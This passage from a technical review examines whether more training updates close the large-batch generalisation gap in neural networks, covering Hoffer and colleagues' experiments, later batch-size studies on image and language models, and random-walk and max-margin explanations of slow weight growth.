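| C1 | CIFAR-10 | 87.80% | 83.95% | 86.15% | 86.4% | 88.20% |
| ResNet-44 | CIFAR-10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
| VGG | CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 91.50% | 93.03% |
| C3 | CIFAR-100 | 61.25% | 51.50% | 57.38% | 57.5% | 63.20% |
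| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |
| AlexNet, 4,096 | ImageNet | 57.10% | 41.23% | 53.25% | 54.92% | 59.5% |
| AlexNet, 8,192 | ImageNet | 57.10% | 41.23% | 53.25% | 53.93% | 59.5% |

Because of memory limits, Hoffer and colleagues ran AlexNet's "large batch" and "higher learning rate" columns at a batch size of 2,048, which is why those figures are the same in both AlexNet rows. The rise from 53.25% to 54.92% therefore reflects both ghost batch normalisation and a doubling of the batch size, and it probably understates the effect of the normalisation.

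The last column supports the practical claim well. With equal numbers of updates, every network ended above its small-batch baseline except the Wide ResNet, which fell short by 0.13 points. The gap closed on four data sets and across designs from a plain fully connected network to residual ones.

The middle columns are harder to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the problem is the number of updates, not the batch size. On the MNIST and CIFAR networks, the first two changes closed between 45% (F1) and 90% (VGG) of the gap without adding any updates. Most of the gap on five of those six networks came from keeping a learning rate and a normalisation method suited to a smaller batch.

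Hoffer and colleagues can reply that a higher learning rate moves the weights further per update, as their theory requires. That is fair, but it implies that the distance matters and that more updates are only one way to increase it, which would make the paper's title slightly inaccurate.

Ghost batch normalisation added only 0.05 to 0.25 points on the three networks taken from Keskar and colleagues, but 1.20 to 2.90 points on ResNet-44, VGG and the Wide ResNet.

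One referee thought the largest improvement seemed to come from regime adaptation. In the published table, this is true only for F1 and the Wide ResNet. Changing the learning rate made the larger difference on the other networks. Neither ranking means much, because the gain from each change depends on which changes came before it. Regime adaptation might have accounted for most of the improvement if it had been applied first.

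### Comparisons the experiment lacks

The table has no column for regime adaptation by itself. A third referee asked whether it would have been enough without ghost batch normalisation, and said that showing this would strengthen the paper. Some evidence suggests it would have been enough. Hoffer and colleagues write that regime adaptation and the learning-rate change together eliminated the gap in their plots. Two of the sample commands in their code also combine these two changes with ordinary batch normalisation, for ResNet-44 at a batch size of 2,048 and the Wide ResNet at 1,024. They do not report the purest test of the title's claim, which would be a large-batch run with the original learning rate, ordinary normalisation and 32 times the epochs.

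A more important omission is that Hoffer and colleagues did not train the small-batch networks for as many epochs as the large-batch ones. With equal updates, the large-batch networks saw each image 32 times as often (16 times for the Wide ResNet and 64 times for AlexNet at a batch size of 8,192). If the small-batch C3 had also improved from 61.25% to 63% or more with 32 times the training, a gap would have reappeared at equal epochs, and the improvement would be due to long training in general.

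If the number of updates were all that mattered, equal updates should give equal accuracy, but some runs beat their baselines. The paper gives one figure per setting, with no spread across runs. On 10,000 test images, chance in the choice of images alone gives a score near 93% a standard error of about 0.26 points. ResNet-44's lead of 0.24 points is within that, so it could be luck. C3's lead of 1.95 points is harder to attribute to chance, and AlexNet's lead of 2.4 points, on 50,000 test images, is far too large to be explained by the choice of images.

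Something besides the number of updates was helping these networks, possibly the extra exposure to each image. Another possibility is the side effect of the square-root rule. When the number of updates is equal, the rule matches the noise in each step to that of the small-batch run but makes the average downhill step several times as large.

They also set the large-batch learning rate by formula instead of searching for the best one. A better learning rate may have closed some of the 2.33-point gap that ResNet-44 still had before regime adaptation.

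Matching the number of updates took 32 times the computation, and one referee asked to see accuracy plotted against real time. Hoffer and colleagues had set out to learn why large batches generalise worse, and they left whether large batches could also save time as a separate, open question. In the final version they credit other researchers with settling it soon afterwards, with fast large-batch training on ImageNet and a linear learning-rate rule.

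The experiment does not directly support the part of the theory about flat minima, because Hoffer and colleagues never measured flatness. They report accuracy and distance from the initial weights, but no Hessian or sharpness score for any trained network. In an appendix, they sample the loss surface of ResNet-44 at 1,000 random points within a distance of about 10 from the initial weights, but they do this before training, to test their random-walk model.

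The referee who doubted that the random walk had anything to do with flatness suggested that training might need many updates to reach any minimum, sharp or flat, because the weights first pass a series of saddle points. At a saddle point, the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, and points with fewer downward directions would take longer to reach. The referee thought this only marginally affected the paper's message, but advised against framing the work so strictly around Keskar and colleagues.

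Both readings predict the accuracies in the table. Measuring the sharpness of the large-batch networks before and after regime adaptation would have helped distinguish them. The question was open because some of the large-batch networks in Keskar and colleagues' experiments had caught up in accuracy while staying sharp.

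## Whether equal updates remove the gap

Too few updates don't always explain the large-batch gap. Very large batches have fallen short of small ones even with equal updates and a well-chosen learning rate. Large batches have also matched small ones with about a thirtieth of the updates, so making far fewer updates doesn't always create a gap.

### How the budget decides the verdict

Shallue and colleagues found that the same training runs favoured larger or smaller batches depending on whether they limited updates or epochs. They trained many models at each batch size and took the best validation error within each limit. Larger batches did better under the update limit, where they train on more data, while smaller batches did better under the epoch limit, where they make more updates.

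A third option is to set no limit and train until performance stops improving. Shallue and colleagues came close to this on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, and the differences between batch sizes became small enough to be due to chance. Small batches needed millions of updates to get this far. Even after up to 25 hours per run, the researchers were not certain that performance had levelled off at the smallest and largest batch sizes. On a collection of news text, they could not train a Transformer, the design behind most language models, until it stopped improving, and the runs with the most computation did best.

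An update budget gives large batches an advantage, which may also explain why Hoffer and colleagues' large-batch runs slightly beat most of their small-batch baselines.

### Equal accuracy with a thirtieth of the updates

Training for a fixed number of epochs is a harder test for large batches because they make fewer updates. In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017) trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on ImageNet for 90 epochs with batches of 256 and again with batches of 8,192. The large-batch run matched the small-batch run's accuracy with about 14,000 updates, compared with about 450,000.

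Their main tool was the linear scaling rule: multiply the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. To see why this might work, compare *k* small-batch updates with one update on the same *k* batches combined. If *g<sub>j</sub>* is the gradient on batch *j*, the two procedures end at

$$w_{t+k} = w_t - \eta \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} g_j(w_{t+j}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat{w}_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\hat{\eta}}{k} \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} g_j(w_t)$$

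The small-batch run recomputes its gradient at each new position, while the large-batch run computes all its gradients at the starting point. If the weights move so little that the gradients hardly change, and the large-batch learning rate is *k* times the small-batch rate, both runs end in about the same place. Here *k* is 32, so the rate goes from 0.1 to 3.2.

The assumption fails early in training, when the network changes quickly. Goyal and colleagues therefore used a gradual warm-up, raising the learning rate in equal steps from 0.1 to 3.2 over the first five epochs. The table gives average validation error over five runs.

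| Batch size | Learning rate | Warm-up | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | none | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 (unchanged) | none | 41.67% |
| 8,192 | 0.57 (square-root rule) | gradual | 26.22% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear rule) | none | 24.84% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear rule) | five epochs at 0.1 | 25.88% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear rule) | gradual | 23.74% |

The remaining difference of 0.14 points is about the size of the variation between runs. Leaving the learning rate unchanged, as Keskar and colleagues did, lowered accuracy by 18 points in this setting. The square-root rule that Hoffer and colleagues used left a gap of 2.6 points, though they paired it with equal updates, not equal epochs.

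Goyal and colleagues also computed batch-normalisation statistics on groups of 32 images whatever the total batch size, which amounts to ghost batch normalisation. So their recipe includes versions of the first two changes that Hoffer and colleagues made, but not the third.

This result is a problem for the claim that the number of updates causes the gap. The learning rates of the two runs add up to about the same total, so it still fits the claim that the gap depends on how far training moves the weights.

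With this recipe, error rose once batches exceeded about 8,192, and at those sizes training error was also worse throughout the run. These networks were failing to learn the training set in the time allowed, unlike those of Keskar and colleagues. Akiba and Suzuki (2017), in *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD*, increased the batch size to about 32,000 at 90 epochs, with a different warm-up and other adjustments. They reached 74.9% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for Goyal and colleagues at 8,192, though the two systems differed in other ways too.

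### Tuning every batch size separately

A scaling rule favours the batch size at which researchers chose the original settings. Instead of using one, Shallue and colleagues tuned the learning rate, the momentum and, where they used one, the schedule separately for each batch size, usually with 100 runs that did not diverge. They trained 168,160 models on 35 workloads, each a combination of network, data set and optimiser. For each batch size, they counted the updates that the fastest run needed to reach a fixed validation error.

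In every workload, doubling the batch size at first halved the number of updates. The savings then shrank until a larger batch saved nothing. Depending on the workload, the halving stopped at batch sizes between 16 and 8,192, and the savings ended at batch sizes between roughly 512 and 65,536.

An epoch budget is therefore fair to a large batch only while doubling the batch size still halves the number of updates needed. The batch size at which this stops depends partly on the optimiser. For a small residual network on CIFAR-10, it was 16 with plain SGD and 256 with Nesterov momentum. Masters and Luschi reported in 2018 that accuracy on this task fell with batches larger than 16, but they tried only plain SGD.

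A larger batch never needed more updates to reach the target. Shallue and colleagues found no evidence that larger batches necessarily hurt performance on new data, and concluded that differences in tuning and budgets could explain much of the disagreement between earlier papers.

This conclusion is best read narrowly, because the targets were generally chosen to be reliably reachable in a practical amount of time. Testing against such targets measures how quickly each batch size gets to a good result, but it can miss differences in the best result each could reach.

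The other reason is their own experience with ResNet-50 on ImageNet. With batches above 16,384, they could not reach the target of 25% error within the training budget until they added label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct class. Label smoothing lowered error by up to one percentage point at large batch sizes and had no apparent effect at small ones. It worked by reducing overfitting. Neither a stronger penalty on large weights nor Gaussian noise added to the gradients had helped.

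So tuning the learning rate could not restore everything that large batches lost here. Shallue and colleagues accept that small-batch noise can act as a regulariser, but argue that another regulariser can replace it. On their account, larger batches need not hurt, which is a weaker claim than saying that batch size does not matter.

### Equal updates, lower accuracy

Shallue and colleagues had noted that Hoffer and colleagues' experiments, which mostly used batches of 4,096, could not rule out a generalisation gap at larger sizes. Smith, Elsen and De (2020) found such a gap in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They trained a 16-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 9,765 updates at each of eight batch sizes. At every size they searched for the best learning rate, running each rate 15 times and averaging the best 12 runs. They used momentum throughout and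 kept the ghost batch size at 64, so the noise from batch normalisation did not change.

In the table, the effective learning rate is the ordinary rate divided by one minus the momentum coefficient, which makes it ten times the ordinary rate here.

| Batch size | Epochs | Best effective learning rate | Final training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 4 | 0.232 | 93.5% |
| 512 | 100 | 4 | 0.171 | 94.2% |
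| 1,024 | 200 | 8 | 0.107 | 94.5% |
| 2,048 | 400 | 8 | 0.058 | 94.9% |
| 4,096 | 800 | 16 | 0.025 | 94.7% |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 4 | 0.017 | 94.6% |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 32 | 0.019 | 92.5% |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 32 | 0.039 | 89.9% |

Accuracy rises up to a batch size of 2,048, as expected under an update budget. It stays nearly steady up to 8,192, then drops sharply. The runs with the two largest batch sizes reached a lower training loss than the run with 2,048, so they had not failed to learn the training set.

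The result is compatible with the equal-updates experiment. Hoffer and colleagues used batches of 4,096 on CIFAR-10, and at that size this network was only 0.2 points below its peak. If they had used batches of 16,384, a third of the training set, equal updates might well have failed to remove the gap.

Overfitting through repetition could also explain the drop in accuracy, since training with a batch size of 16,384 went through the images 3,200 times. Smith and colleagues tested this by training for fewer updates at that batch size, which did not raise accuracy. With a batch size of 64, the same network stopped improving after about 800 epochs and was no worse at 6,400. Repetition alone is therefore a poor explanation for the drop.

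The accuracy of a larger Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 fell from 80.2% at a batch size of 2,048 to 78.1% at 8,192, again with a lower training loss. A supporting experiment with an LSTM, an older type of language model, is less clear. When the LSTM was trained on a small collection of text, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 81.7 with batches of 64 to 92.2 with batches of 256. However, the model made 160 passes through the text with the larger batches and only 40 with the smaller ones. Even at a batch size of 64, perplexity got worse after 56 passes, so repetition could explain the result without any effect from noise.

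### Noise, curvature and temperature

Smith and colleagues explain the drop by separating two regimes of training. They write one update, with learning rate *η* and batch size *M*, as

$$\Delta w \approx -\eta\,\nabla L(w) + \sqrt{\eta T}\;\nu, \qquad T = \frac{\eta}{M}$$

where *ν* is random noise whose covariance does not depend on batch size. They call *T* the temperature, by analogy with the random motion of particles in a warm fluid.

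When batches are small, training is **noise-dominated**. The learning rate is low enough that the gradient hardly changes over several updates, and noise limits how high the rate can usefully go. Over *n* updates, the weights move downhill by *nη* times the gradient, with noise of size √(*nηT*). One update with a learning rate of *nη* at the same temperature *T* gives the same movement and noise. Two runs with the same temperature and number of epochs should therefore perform alike, which also gives the linear scaling rule.

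When batches are large, training is **curvature-dominated**. Near a minimum, a noiseless update multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − *ηλ* in a direction with Hessian eigenvalue *λ*. If *η* is above 2/*λ*, each update overshoots and lands further away than it started. The largest eigenvalue therefore sets a ceiling on the learning rate:

$$\eta < \frac{2}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

Batch size does not appear in this formula. As the batch grows, the linear rule raises the learning rate until it reaches the ceiling. After that, each doubling of the batch halves the temperature, and ordinary tuning cannot restore it.

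The Wide ResNet, trained for 200 epochs per run, behaved much as this predicts. With plain SGD, the best learning rate rose in proportion to batch size up to about 512 and then stayed constant, and test accuracy began to fall at about the same batch size. Momentum, which damps oscillation along steep directions, allowed higher effective learning rates and larger batches. This also explains why momentum helped at large batch sizes and made no difference at small ones in the experiments of Shallue and colleagues.

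The equal-updates table fits the temperature account less well. At a batch size of 2,048, the best effective rate was 8, which gives a temperature of 0.0039. Keeping that temperature at a batch size of 16,384 would take a rate of 64, and the best rate was 32, which is fairly close. But at 8,192 the best rate was only 4. Compared with 16,384, the temperature was a quarter as high (0.0005), yet accuracy was two points higher.

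The temperature formula assumes a low learning rate, so it may not measure the useful noise once the effects of curvature dominate. The table is good evidence that very large batches lose accuracy even with equal updates, but weaker evidence that temperature alone determines how much they lose. Smith and colleagues restrict their conclusions to the networks and the simple type of schedule they used, and say that a better schedule might avoid the loss of accuracy.

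### Training on the whole data set at once

In *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the largest possible batch, all 50,000 training images, which removes the noise from sampling batches. They also kept the batch-normalisation groups fixed so that these added no randomness.

With settings suited to small batches, full-batch training did about 20 points worse than SGD. Changes were then added one at a time, so each full-batch row below includes the changes in the rows above it.

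| Training | Updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batch size 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, small-batch settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training and a gentler schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty on groups of 128, doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Gradient penalty on groups of 32 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Longer training added 12 points, but the learning rate schedule changed at the same time. The new schedule raised the rate to 0.4 over 400 updates and then lowered it slowly.

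Gradient clipping added 6.5 points. It shrank any gradient longer than 0.25 to that length, which limits how far one update can move the weights. Full-batch training at a useful learning rate had sudden spikes in loss, and clipping let it recover from them. With clipping, training loss was about as low as with SGD, but validation error was still around 6%, compared with about 4% for SGD.

The gradient penalty, with the higher learning rate that it made useful, closed the rest. It adds a term to the loss:

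$$L(w) + \frac{\eta}{4K}\sum_{b=1}^{K} \lVert \nabla L_b(w) \rVert^2$$

where *K* is the number of groups and *L<sub>b</sub>* is the loss on group *b*. Earlier theoretical work had derived this term as an approximation of what SGD does implicitly when its steps are not tiny: it favours weights at which the gradient is small on every batch, not only on average. Adding the penalty to SGD barely changed its accuracy (95.81%), which fits the idea that SGD already has most of the benefit.

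How much each change contributes depends on the order in which the changes are added. Clipping alone raised the 300-update run to 84.40%, and clipping with the stronger penalty raised it to 86.28%. Without clipping, 3,000 updates with the stronger penalty reached 91.08%. With all the other changes in place, increasing the updates from 300 to 3,000 added about nine points, but a further increase to 6,000 added nothing.

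Full-batch training had to run longer to remove the gap, but it did not need as many updates as SGD. The best full-batch runs used ten times as many epochs as SGD and made one thirty-ninth as many updates.

Data augmentation is another source of randomness, so Geiping and colleagues replaced it with a fixed set of ten altered versions of each image. Full-batch training then reached 95.11% accuracy and SGD 95.20%. Random noise is evidently not necessary for good generalisation on CIFAR-10. Three larger networks gave similar results with the same settings, and a fourth came within half a point of SGD. These results all come from one small data set, and the method needs far more computation than SGD.

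These results remove much of the conflict between Smith and colleagues and Shallue and colleagues. Removing the noise lowers accuracy at very large batch sizes when training is ordinary and only the learning rate is tuned, but it need not do so when a regulariser has the same effect as the noise. The choice of regulariser matters. Label smoothing helped on ImageNet, but in full-batch training on CIFAR-10 it did not reliably improve on longer training alone and gave no further benefit when added to clipping.

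At moderate batch sizes, equal updates are usually enough to close the gap, and a higher learning rate can often close it with less compute. At very large batch sizes, the loss of gradient noise becomes a separate problem that more updates do not solve, so the claim that only the number of updates matters is too strong.

### Language models and the critical batch size

Image classifiers are trained on the same pictures hundreds of times, whereas large language models are usually trained on most of their text only once. Because nearly every batch is new, a language model cannot do well by memorising its training set, and its training loss is already a fair measure of performance on new text. The remaining large-batch gap is therefore mostly a difference in how efficiently training lowers the loss.

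Equal updates are also harder to arrange, because the larger batch needs proportionally more new text, and any improvement could come from that text. Researchers therefore usually compare batch sizes at an equal number of tokens, effectively an epoch budget. The critical batch size is the largest batch that, with a suitable learning rate, lowers the loss about as much per token as smaller batches do.

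It grows with the amount of training text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a rule that Zhang and colleagues fitted to experiments in 2024:

$$B^{*} = 22.91 \times D^{0.47}$$

where *D* is the number of training tokens and *B\** is the critical batch size in tokens. This gives about 390,000 tokens for a run of one billion tokens and 4.1 million for a run of 152 billion. Since the batch grows only about as fast as the square root of the data, the number of updates has to grow too, from about 2,600 to 37,000 in this example. Longer runs still need more updates, even at the largest efficient batch size.

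Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured how the critical batch size changes during a run. They defined it as the largest batch size whose final loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at smaller batch sizes. They continued training from saved versions of the OLMo language models with one billion and seven billion weights, running each for two billion tokens at several batch sizes. They raised the learning rate with the square root of batch size. The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each. The pattern was similar in both models.

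This suggests starting with small batches and enlarging them later. In one run, the smaller model trained on 608 billion tokens while the batch size doubled from 1,024 documents to 2,048 and then to 4,096. Two other runs, used for comparison, kept the batch size fixed. All three runs then trained on a further 50 billion tokens while the learning rate fell to zero.

| Batch size (documents) | Updates saved | Loss before the final stage | Loss after the final stage |
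|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | 0% | 2.6057 | 2.5486 |
| 1,024, rising to 4,096 | 43% | 2.5891 | 2.5433 |
| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.5962 | 2.5506 |

Merrill and colleagues emphasise that the growing batch saved 43% of the updates without raising the loss. The run in the bottom row, with a quarter of the updates, ended with a loss only 0.002 above that of the small-batch run, well inside the tolerance they used to define the critical batch size. It did somewhat worse on question-answering text, where the small-batch run was best, so making fewer updates may still do some harm.

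In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 30 million weights on 600 million tokens, using four optimisers and batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences. They tuned the main settings at each batch size. All four optimisers did best with a batch of one and got worse as batches grew. With sequences of 512 tokens, a batch of one allows about 1.2 million updates and a batch of 4,096 allows fewer than 300, so a shortage of updates is a natural explanation for the worse results with larger batches.

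Gradient noise seems to matter less when training makes a single pass through the data. Marek and colleagues cite Vyas and colleagues, who argue that small-batch noise does not bring the same advantages in this setting as it does over many epochs.

Much of the bad reputation of small batches came from poor settings. Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients, and a coefficient *β*<sub>2</sub> sets how slowly old gradients fade from it. At the common value of 0.95, a gradient's influence halves in about 14 updates, which covers far less text when batches are small. Marek and colleagues keep the half-life constant in tokens instead:

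$$\beta_2^{\text{new}} = \beta_2^{\,M_{\text{new}}/M_{\text{old}}}$$

Reducing the batch size from 512 sequences to one raises the value from 0.95 to 0.9999. In a repeat of an earlier experiment, where batches of 16 and 32 had done worse than batches of 128 and 256, this correction alone removed the difference.

Uneven tuning can also exaggerate the advantage of small batches. In one study, Adam with a batch of one beat a standard recipe with a batch of 512 on a model with 1.3 billion weights, but the researchers had not retuned the standard recipe. When they tuned the learning rate for both on a model with 124 million weights, the two performed equally well. They recommend the smallest batch that keeps the hardware fully busy, which can be a few thousand tokens on a single device and many millions on a large cluster.

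## How far the weights travel and why the distance grows so slowly

In the explanation given by Hoffer and colleagues, distance connects extra updates to flatter minima. They measured how far the weights had moved from their initial values during the first phase of training, while the learning rate was still high. At every batch size, the distance grew roughly as the logarithm of the number of updates *t*:

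$$\lVert w_t - w_0 \rVert \approx c \log t$$

The distance grows only as log *t*, where *t* is the number of updates. Because 2 log *t* equals log *t*², a run has to square its number of updates to double its distance. Weights that travel a given distance in 1,000 updates need a million updates to go twice as far and a trillion to go four times as far.

The constant *c* was largest at a batch size of 128 and smaller for larger batches. The weights in large-batch runs therefore travelled less far, both because their distance grew more slowly with the logarithm of the number of updates and because training for equal epochs gave them fewer updates. The square-root learning-rate rule and ghost batch normalisation brought the slopes closer together, and training every run for the same number of updates removed the second difference. A constant offset between the curves remained, which Hoffer and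 colleagues attributed to gradient clipping.

The same law implies that cutting the number of updates reduces the distance by a much smaller factor. Over 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, a small-batch run makes 78,125 updates and a large-batch run makes 2,441. The natural logarithms of these counts are 11.3 and 7.8, so if the slopes are equal, the small-batch run ends only 44% further from its starting point. If the law also held for Keskar and colleagues' runs, which used Adam, a shortage of updates alone could not have produced their 3-to-10-fold difference in distance.

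### A random walk over growing barriers

A particle that wanders at random over flat ground is typically a distance proportional to √*t* from its starting point after *t* steps, so it needs only four times as many steps to get twice as far. The weights move away from their starting point much more slowly, so something must be slowing them down. Hoffer and colleagues borrowed an explanation from 1980s physics research on particles wandering over a random, hilly landscape. In this analogy, the weights are the particle and the training loss is the height of the ground.

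The argument has four steps:

1. Assume that the loss behaves like a random surface on which points further apart tend to differ more in height. At a separation *d*, the typical difference is proportional to *d*<sup>*α*/2</sup>, where *α* describes how quickly the hills grow.
2. To travel a distance *d*, the weights then have to get past barriers about *d*<sup>*α*/2</sup> high.
3. Noise rarely pushes the weights a long way uphill, so the time needed to get past a barrier grows exponentially with its height.
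4. Inverting that relation gives the distance covered in a given time.

$$t \sim \exp\!\left(d^{\alpha/2}\right) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d \sim (\log t)^{2/\alpha}$$

The measured curves fit *α* = 2, which means barriers grow in proportion to distance. With *α* = 1 the distance would grow as the square of the logarithm, and with *α* = 4 it would grow as the square root of the logarithm.

Hoffer and colleagues checked this value using their 1,000 sampled points around the initial weights of ResNet-44. The points lay in random directions, at distances up to the farthest the weights had travelled in training. The typical change in loss grew in proportion to the distance, as *α* = 2 requires.

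A smooth hillside with no barriers would pass the same test. Over a short distance *r* in a direction *v*, the loss on any smooth surface changes by about *r* times the slope in that direction:

$$L(w_0 + r v) - L(w_0) \approx r\, \nabla L(w_0)^{\top} v$$

Across many random directions, the typical size of this change is proportional to *r*, whatever the surface looks like further away. The problem also extends to longer distances, because a random surface that obeyed the *α* = 2 relation exactly between every pair of points would be a tilted plane, which has no barriers. The check is consistent with the barrier model but gives almost no evidence that barriers exist.

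### The search for barriers

Xing, Arpit and colleagues (2018), in *A Walk with SGD*, looked for barriers along the path of training. They computed the full training loss at ten points on the straight line between the weights before and after each update. They counted a barrier if the loss somewhere in between was higher than at both ends. The table gives the number of barriers in one epoch of 450 updates.

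| Network and data | Epoch 1 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 25 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 13 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 23 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0 | 3 | 5 | not run |

Almost no updates crossed a barrier, least of all in the early phase that the random-walk model describes. Along most updates, the loss dipped in the middle, as if the weights were jumping from one wall of a valley to the other. The valley floor had bumps, but the weights passed above them. Xing and colleagues present this as direct evidence against Hoffer and colleagues' account.

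The test could miss a slow climb. If each update moves the weights mostly across the valley, they could climb along it over hundreds of updates without any single update showing a peak. Still, anyone who argues that the barriers exist must now explain why they don't appear where the model requires them.

Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, tested the comparison with physics. In a glass, particles get stuck for long periods, and the material changes more slowly as it ages. They found a similar slowdown in neural networks while the loss was falling. But they also found it in a network with a single hidden layer of 10,000 units, and theory suggests that such networks have no barriers if the layer is large enough. They attribute the slowdown to a growing number of flat directions, in which moving the weights barely changes the loss, rather than to barriers.

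Their networks also reached a loss near zero, whereas a comparable glass would stay stuck at a higher energy for an exponentially long time. The network behaved like a glass only when they cut the hidden layer to ten units, too few to fit the training data. Barriers may therefore matter for networks that are small relative to their data, but Hoffer and colleagues were trying to explain a different case.

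Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, found mixed evidence of glassy dynamics after training about ten thousand small networks. They first used SGD to bring the weights into a low-loss region, then switched to training with precisely controlled noise. They saw some ageing when the noise was weak. They did not see caging, in which a particle rattles around in a small space before it escapes, and the time the weights took to move away from their earlier positions stayed finite at every non-zero noise level. The measurements began after the first period of SGD, so they are better evidence about the landscape late in training than about the early logarithmic phase.

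The logarithmic growth doesn't seem to last. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, took five standard image networks already trained on ImageNet and trained each for ten more epochs. Accuracy had stopped improving, but the weights kept moving at a nearly constant speed. Their squared distance from the trained starting point grew as a power of the number of updates, much faster than a logarithm. Kunin and colleagues attribute this growth to oscillations in the directions of highest curvature, combined with noise and momentum. They measured distance from the trained weights, not the original random ones, so their curve doesn't simply continue the earlier logarithmic one.

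A rugged loss surface need not slow training down. *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks* (2020) describes a two-dimensional model in which a fractal-like landscape made SGD travel faster than an ordinary random walk and helped it escape from local minima. Explanations based on a rugged loss surface can therefore predict slow or fast movement, depending on the kind of ruggedness assumed.

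### From distance to width

Even if barriers do slow the weights down, the argument for training longer depends on the claim that the weights must travel at least a distance *d* to reach a minimum of width *d*. Hoffer and colleagues state this without a proof or an experiment.

A simple geometrical argument suggests that the weights must travel farther to reach a wider flat region. If the region is a ball of radius *d*, the initial weights lie outside it because their loss is high, so its centre must be more than *d* away. But training does not have to reach the centre. The edge could be very close to the starting point, and the loss may be low as soon as the weights are inside. Real flat regions are also unlikely to be balls, since the loss can be nearly constant along some directions and steep along others, so a single width describes them poorly.

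A bigger difficulty is that the claim gives only a necessary condition. If the weights must travel far to reach flat minima, a short run will miss them, but a long run could still end in a distant sharp minimum. Distance alone does not make training favour flat minima, so something else must. The usual candidate is gradient noise, the cause that Hoffer and colleagues had wanted to replace with the number of updates.

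### Slow growth without barriers

Two of the three researchers who wrote *Train longer, generalize better* soon helped produce a rival explanation for the slow growth in distance. Soudry and colleagues proved that the weights of a linear classifier can grow logarithmically on a loss surface with no barriers.

Their main result applies to data that a linear rule can separate without mistakes. Each example *x<sub>n</sub>* has a label *y<sub>n</sub>* of +1 or −1, and the classifier decides by the sign of *w*<sup>⊤</sup>*x<sub>n</sub>*. Training uses gradient descent on the logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy:

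$$L(w) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log\!\left(1 + e^{-y_n w^{\top} x_n}\right)$$

From any starting point, and with any sufficiently small learning rate, the weights after *t* updates are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t)$$

Here *ŵ* is the shortest vector for which *y<sub>n</sub>ŵ*<sup>⊤</sup>*x<sub>n</sub>* is at least 1 on every example. The remainder *ρ*(*t*) stays bounded for almost every data set. In degenerate cases it can grow, but no faster than log log *t*.

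The direction of *ŵ* is the one that gives the largest margin. The margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example:

$$\gamma(w) = \min_n \frac{y_n\, w^{\top} x_n}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Dividing by the length of *w* ensures that larger weights alone do not count as a larger margin.

The logarithm comes from the shape of the loss. Once the classifier gets an example right, that example's contribution to the gradient is roughly exp(−*y<sub>n</sub>w*<sup>⊤</sup>*x<sub>n</sub>*). This contribution shrinks exponentially as the weights grow, so each further increase takes longer than the last. It shrinks most slowly for the examples nearest the boundary, which end up supplying nearly all of the gradient and turn the weights towards the direction that keeps the boundary as far from those examples as possible.

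The loss falls in proportion to 1/*t*, but the gap between the margin and its maximum shrinks only in proportion to 1/log *t*. For example, if *ŵ* and *ρ* both have length 1 and are at right angles, the weights point about 8.2° away from the best direction after 1,000 updates. After a million updates, the loss is about a thousandth of what it was at 1,000, but the angle has only halved, to 4.1°. The classifier's boundary can therefore still be moving when the training loss seems to have stopped falling.

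Soudry and colleagues' long run on CIFAR-10 fits this pattern, although it used a convolutional network, to which the theorem does not directly apply. The norm (overall size) of the weights grew about as a logarithm should:

| Epoch | Weight norm | Exact logarithmic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| 100 | 16.5 | 15.8 |
| 200 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 20.2 |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 25.3 |
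| 4,000 | 27.5 | 27.5 |

The last column shows a curve that grows exactly with the logarithm of the epoch and passes through the first and last norms. The measured norms stay within 1.6 of it.

The theory also explains how validation loss can rise while validation error falls, as happened in this run. If the maximum-margin classifier gets a validation example wrong, with *yŵ*<sup>⊤</sup>*x* = −0.2, the loss on that example is about 1.6 after 1,000 updates and 2.8 after a million, ignoring the bounded term. It counts as one mistake both times, but the classifier has become more confident in the wrong answer. A few examples like this can raise the average loss while small shifts of the boundary correct other mistakes.

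In the final version of their paper, Hoffer and colleagues mention this work as a suggested explanation for the logarithmic growth they had observed. This explanation doesn't require barriers, but it doesn't fit their measurements perfectly, because the theorem describes the late stage of training, when the classifier already gets every training example right, and they measured distance in the first phase.

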